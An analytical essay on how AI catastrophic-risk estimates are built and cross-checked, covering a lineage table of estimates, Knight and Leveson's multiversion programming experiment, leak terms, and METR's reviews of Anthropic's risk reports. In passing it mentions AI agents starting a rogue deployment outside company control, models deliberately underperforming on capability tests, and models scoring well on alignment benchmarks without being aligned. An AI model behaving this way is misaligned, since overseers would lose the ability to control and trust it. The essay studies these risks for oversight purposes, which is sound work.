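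### A lineage table for AI risk estimates

Some published assessments use neither Carlsmith's premises nor SaferAI's factors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, including that the company's Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considers whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run inside an AI company but outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) discusses the AI's motive, opportunity and means in turn.

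| Estimate | Structure | Event | Date | Evidence | Estimators | Funder or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Six premises, multiplied | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 2021 | Written arguments | Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy |
| Superforecasters | The same six premises | The same | 2022–2023 | Written arguments and discussion | Superforecasters | Mostly Open Philanthropy |
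| SaferAI's cyber models | Four factors, multiplied | Yearly damage from nine kinds of attack | 2025 | Past incidents, two benchmarks | Nine experts, one language model | SaferAI |
| Anthropic | Eight claims | Catastrophic harm from its own misaligned models | August 2026 | Mostly the company's own tests and monitoring | Company staff | Anthropic |
| METR | Means, motive and opportunity | Rogue deployment inside an AI company | Early 2026 | Evidence gathered with four AI companies | METR staff | METR |

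The five estimates use four structures, but a stricter count gives fewer. Carlsmith and SaferAI both multiply conditional steps, and a rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity together, so in three of the four structures harm happens only if every item on a list happens. As with families of climate models, the count depends on how similar models must be for the researcher to group them together.

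Only two of the five estimates in the table concern the same event, and those two share a structure. The table therefore contains no multi-model ensemble in the strict sense, with different structures applied to the same question. The nearest thing to one comes from Good Judgment, which asked its superforecasters about the risk directly. Their answers implied a higher risk than the premises did.

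The table also shows links unrelated to structure, such as Open Philanthropy's funding of the work in the first two rows. The last two rows probably share some evidence, because Anthropic took part in METR's assessment. SaferAI and Anthropic also both used Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of SaferAI's estimates of AI's effect, and Anthropic's report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of Claude.

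A table like this takes perhaps a day to build, but it won't show an idea that everyone in a small field has adopted without citing it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

An obvious remedy is to have several teams work separately. Software engineers tested how well this works in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never fail together.

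For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

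The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, a 640-fold improvement.

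Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. They concluded that minor changes, such as using different programming languages, would not have helped much.

Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed the multi-version approach, objected that the students in the experiment were inexperienced, that the programs had been tested too little before acceptance, and that the development process was not strict enough for a fair trial of the method. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested the assumption of independence, not whether voting is worthwhile, and that the Los Angeles group's own experiments had also used students. The critics may be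 right that a stricter process would have left fewer shared faults, but anyone who multiplies failure rates needs evidence that the faults are independent, and a stricter process doesn't provide that by itself.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

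(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate if the programs failed independently, and the second is positive whenever difficulty varies. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is 1% × 0.1², or one in 10,000.

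Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended this to teams that must use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between the difficulties each method encounters. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be zero or even negative. In theory, the programs can then fail together no more often than independence predicts, which separating the teams cannot achieve on its own.

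Analysts who fill in SaferAI's four factors or Carlsmith's six premises are in a similar position to the 27 students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Anyone who thinks in those steps will find some futures hard to foresee, such as an attack that succeeds by a second path after the first one fails. The analysts are also worse off in one respect, because a risk template can itself be wrong, and everyone who follows it correctly will then make the same error. Knight and Leveson treated their specification as correct, so the errors they counted were the programmers' own.

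### Separate teams and different structures

SaferAI's researchers suggest that separate teams build models from scratch and compare them only afterwards. Each team needs the same definition of the event so that their answers can be compared, but Knight and Leveson's result indicates that teams shouldn't be given a list of steps, a set of benchmarks or the other teams' numbers.

Having several teams model the same scenarios is expensive. According to Murray and colleagues, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field at risk, and such people are scarce. SaferAI's ransomware panel cost $10,000. At that price, five teams that each ran a panel for nine scenarios would spend $450,000 on panels alone, and they might have to ask the same few experts each time.

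Organizers can also assign different structures on purpose. Several are available:

- Rodriguez and colleagues start from a large set of real incidents in which attackers used AI and estimate how much AI cuts the cost of the most expensive steps, where SaferAI estimates how likely each step is to succeed.
- A team could list what survival requires and work backwards from that, as Soares suggested for AI catastrophe.
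- A coarse model could sit beside a detailed one. An expert who estimates how often attackers get into a network draws on every route they know of, while a model that splits the break-in into sub-steps covers only the routes it lists.

Modellers can use the coarse model as an easy check on the detailed one. Suppose experts put the overall chance of a break-in at 30%, but the detailed model's two routes give 18%. The gap may come from bad numbers or from a third route that the detailed model lacks, so the modellers can ask the experts which routes they had in mind.

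### The case against forced diversity

A model built mainly to be different can be a bad model. Suppose two careful models put a risk at 2% and 3%, and a third, assembled quickly for variety, puts it at 40% because its builder counted one danger twice. The average is 15%, and the wide range looks like real uncertainty even though it comes from the double counting.

We can work out how bad a model has to be before it does harm. Suppose an existing estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, a new one has a standard deviation of s, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. Neither is systematically too high or too low. The plain average of the two is more accurate than the existing estimate alone only if

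s² + 2ρs < 3.

With uncorrelated errors, the new model can be up to 1.7 times as inaccurate and still help. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 1.3, and at 0.8 it is 1.1. An unusual model can therefore be less accurate than a near-copy and still help, but only up to a point. For catastrophic AI risk, nobody knows s or ρ, so nobody can show that adding a given model would help.

Another objection to forced diversity is that three teams with a third of the budget each may all produce poor models, while one well-funded team might find a step that all three missed. Forced diversity is easiest to defend when the additional structure has its own evidence, such as incident data for a cost-based model. It also helps if organizers accept or reject a structure before they see its results. Otherwise they may keep an outlier because it adds variety or drop it because it's awkward, and either choice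 changes the range of estimates.

### Reporting by structure, with room for what is missing

Modellers can avoid part of the averaging problem by reporting each model's result separately. If three model structures give 2%, 5% and 20%, the mean is 9%, a figure that none of them produced. A report could instead list the three results, each with its parameter range and the assumption it most depends on. A reader who rejects one assumption can then ignore the result that depends on it.

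Manski makes a similar case for policy research in general. He argues that researchers should openly show the trade-off between weak assumptions, which usually give a range, and strong ones, which give an exact figure. He calls contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes" when they rest on different assumptions and researchers present them as exact. Reporting results by model structure can create the same problem if each team publishes a single number as certain. It also leaves officials without one figure to compare with a legal threshold, and they may pick the result that suits them.

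No set of rows covers the paths that every model omits. In the networks of linked probabilities that SaferAI uses, the standard device for this is a leak term, an additional probability that the harm happens by some route outside the model. If the model gives a risk of p and the leak is ℓ, the total is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − ℓ).

For the warehouse, a 2% flood risk and a 3% leak term combine to give 4.9%, close to the true 5%. Murray and colleagues set their leak terms to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not included every path to success.

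For common events, modellers can use records to estimate the leak, which is the risk from paths the model leaves out. If 10 of 40 past warehouse losses followed no path in the model, the model covers three quarters of the risk, and a modelled risk of 2% should be about 2.7%. For AI catastrophe the leak can only be a judgment, like the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for cases outside his six premises. The leak can easily exceed the modelled risk. If the modelled risk is 0.1% and the leak is 3%, almost all of the total comes from the leak. It's still better to report the leak, since leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

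A leak term only raises an estimate. If the template leaves out a safeguard, such as staff who move the stock upstairs, the modeller needs a separate factor to lower the result.

Some uncertainties also affect every model in the set. All of SaferAI's estimates depend on tests of AI capabilities, which may understate those capabilities because the testers tried too little or the AI deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other parameter if modellers represented it explicitly. Each simulation run should draw one value for it and apply that value to all nine models, because separate draws would treat the models' errors as independent.

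### What is a second opinion worth?

Reviewing an existing model takes less work than building a new one. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers model their own risks, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with set limits. In a small test of whether reviewers notice mistakes, SaferAI researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The researchers could also have deleted a path from the model to test whether the expert noticed that something was missing.

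In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave a second opinion on Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gave a best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

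The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could catch bad reasoning but would have had trouble catching bad evidence. Suppose the risk were high and the company had missed it, because of misleading evidence in half of such cases and faulty reasoning in the other half. If the evidence is misleading, a reviewer agrees with the company 90% of the time, the same rate as when the risk really is low. If the reasoning is faulty, the reviewer agrees 20% of the time. Agreement is then 90% likely if the risk is low and 55% likely if it is high, so it multiplies the odds of low risk by about 1.6. Agreement from a reviewer who caught every reasoning error would only double the original odds.

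Access to the internal version did help, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also gets some of its knowledge of the models from its own work. Its review of an earlier model, completed in March (METR, 2026), included evidence from its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

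Agreement for different reasons is partly reassuring. If Anthropic's evidence on alignment turned out to be worthless, METR's argument from limited capabilities would still stand. But the two arguments are not fully separate, because the first of Anthropic's eight claims also concerns capabilities. They also lead to different predictions, like two climate models that match past warming with different aerosol effects. An argument from limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The agreement is therefore evidence about the models of July 2026 but very weak evidence about their successors.

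A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewer sometimes disagrees, as METR has with Anthropic. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion of its section on automated research. When Anthropic updated that section in August, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

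Critics still doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, though it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. The published disagreements make it unlikely that METR simply defers to the company. But close ties can still lead to shared errors, because people who work side by side tend to worry about the same failures and may overlook the same ones.

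Their methods may also share a weakness. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught the models only to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. If so, everyone who relies on those benchmarks shares the same error.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is also weaker evidence because its reviewers read Anthropic's argument before forming their own, whereas separate teams would compare answers only at the end. For METR's first review of such a report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts, and both sides revised their documents after exchanging comments. METR could write down its own estimate and main reasons before reading the company's report, with almost no extra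 work.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence to judge how much of it the two sides share. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.
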